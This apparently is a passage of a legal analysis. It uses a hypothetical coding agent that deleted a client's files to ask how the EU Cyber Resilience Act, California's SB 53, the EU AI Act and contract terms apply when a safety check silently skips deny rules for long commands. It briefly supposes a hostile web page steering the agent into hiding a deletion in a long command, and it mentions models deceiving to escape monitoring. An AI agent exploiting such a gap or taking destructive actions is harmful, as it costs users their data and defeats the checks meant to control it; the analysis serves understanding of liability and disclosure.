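The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) comes closest to requiring makers to tell users about flaws in their safety checks. It applies to makers of "products with digital elements" on the EU market, and it treats the remote processing that a product needs to perform its functions as part of the product. A coding agent on a developer's laptop would normally be covered, together with a classifier that the maker runs on its own servers. An agent that exists only as a cloud service might not be.

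Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. The reports go to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first report is due within 24 hours of the maker learning of the exploitation, a fuller one within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The maker must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability and anything they can do to protect themselves. The Act sets no fixed deadline for telling users, but the authorities may do so themselves if the maker is too slow. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

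The duty to report applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. It doesn't apply in Lena's case because the agent made a mistake. If a hostile web page had steered the agent into hiding the deletion in a long line, the maker would have 24 hours to report it after becoming aware of it. The maker could therefore have to report one customer's loss of files but not another's, even if the same gap allowed both.

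Makers must also report "severe incidents" that affect a product's security, including events that damage its ability to protect important data. The deadlines are similar. This rule does not clearly require that an attacker be involved, so a cautious maker might report Lena's loss too. But the wording seems to fit an event such as an intruder tampering with the maker's updates better than a limit that has been in the code for months.

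Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to tell users about a product's security properties and about known or foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks. A limit that disables deny rules would be one such circumstance. Once a fix is available, makers will have to publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity, the products affected and what users should do, though they may delay this until users have had a chance to update. That would make much of today's voluntary advisory practice mandatory. Products must also record relevant security activity, which might include incomplete checks. Older products are exempt from these later duties unless the maker substantially modifies them. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

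California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, concerns much larger dangers than an incomplete safety check in a coding tool. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's model may not be covered.

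Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Lena's loss of $40,000 is far below that amount. Developers must publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. None of these provisions requires developers to describe how a product checks commands.

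SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This could cover statements about a safety check if a developer listed deny rules among its protections against catastrophe and misdescribed them. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary documentation page about permissions, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

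Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a tool that skips rules because a line is too long involves no deception by the model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so users might not see one even if a developer had to file it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but customers cannot sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

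The reporting duty may expand. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked state agencies how to add more "loss-of-control incidents" to it. It also reported that Illinois and New York have laws similar to SB 53. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California published its recommendations on 18 November, but they are not yet law. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

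The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has a more suitable rule, but the rule applies to few coding agents. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give the organisations that use it instructions describing its limits, its accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. A cap on the safety check would probably belong in those instructions.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists eight areas, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure, and separately covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general tool for writing and running code is not on the list, even if it can do a lot of damage. It could become high-risk if its maker sold it as a safety component for an electricity grid, or if an employer used it to evaluate staff. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk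 duties for the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, which does not affect Lena's tool.

Article 50 applies to more systems but requires less. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark certain AI-generated content. A developer who installed a coding agent already knows it is AI, and the article doesn't require the provider to say which checks the agent ran. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that duty concerns the model and doesn't entitle users to a notice.

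### What the terms of service can exclude

Suppose the maker supplies the tool "as is", under terms that exclude indirect losses and limit liability to the fees paid in the past year. Lena's firm paid $1,200 in that year. US courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. If a court enforces the limit, the firm recovers at most 3% of its $40,000 loss.

Lena's best reply under contract law is that the maker made a specific promise. Many courts apply the Uniform Commercial Code's sales rules to software, though it is less certain that the rules cover cloud subscriptions. Under those rules, a factual statement about a product can become an express warranty if it is part of the bargain, and a general disclaimer cannot cancel a warranty that it contradicts. "Deny rules always apply" could be such a warranty. The maker would answer that the signed terms are the whole agreement and the documentation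 is not part of them. Even if Lena won that argument, the $1,200 limit might still apply, because courts treat a limit on damages separately from a disclaimer of warranties.

What the maker knew could then decide the case. California does not let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 its Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury either. The ruling does not cover a simple breach of contract. If engineers overlooked the effect on deny rules, as probably happened in April, the contract's limit on damages is likely to hold. If the maker knew the promise was false and left it in place so that customers would keep relying on it, Lena could claim fraud and try to recover the full amount.

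The FTC can act against a deceptive claim regardless of what the customer signed. In the EU, a contract cannot exclude or limit liability under the Product Liability Directive, and consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Digital Content Directive. National law governs most claims between businesses. German law, for instance, does not allow a party to exclude liability in advance for its own intentional acts.

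A maker can protect itself better by describing the tool accurately. If the documentation had stated prominently that deny rules did not apply to commands with more than 50 parts, the FTC would have had much less reason to call the documentation deceptive. The statement would also have lowered the level of safety users could expect, although a European court could still find the design defective.

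Lena's customers never accepted the maker's terms, so the $1,200 limit does not bind them. To sue the maker, they would need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract, such as negligence or product liability. They could also sue Lena's firm, which promised to store their albums and chose the tool that deleted them. If that claim succeeded, her firm might have to pay them in full while recovering no more than $1,200 from the maker.
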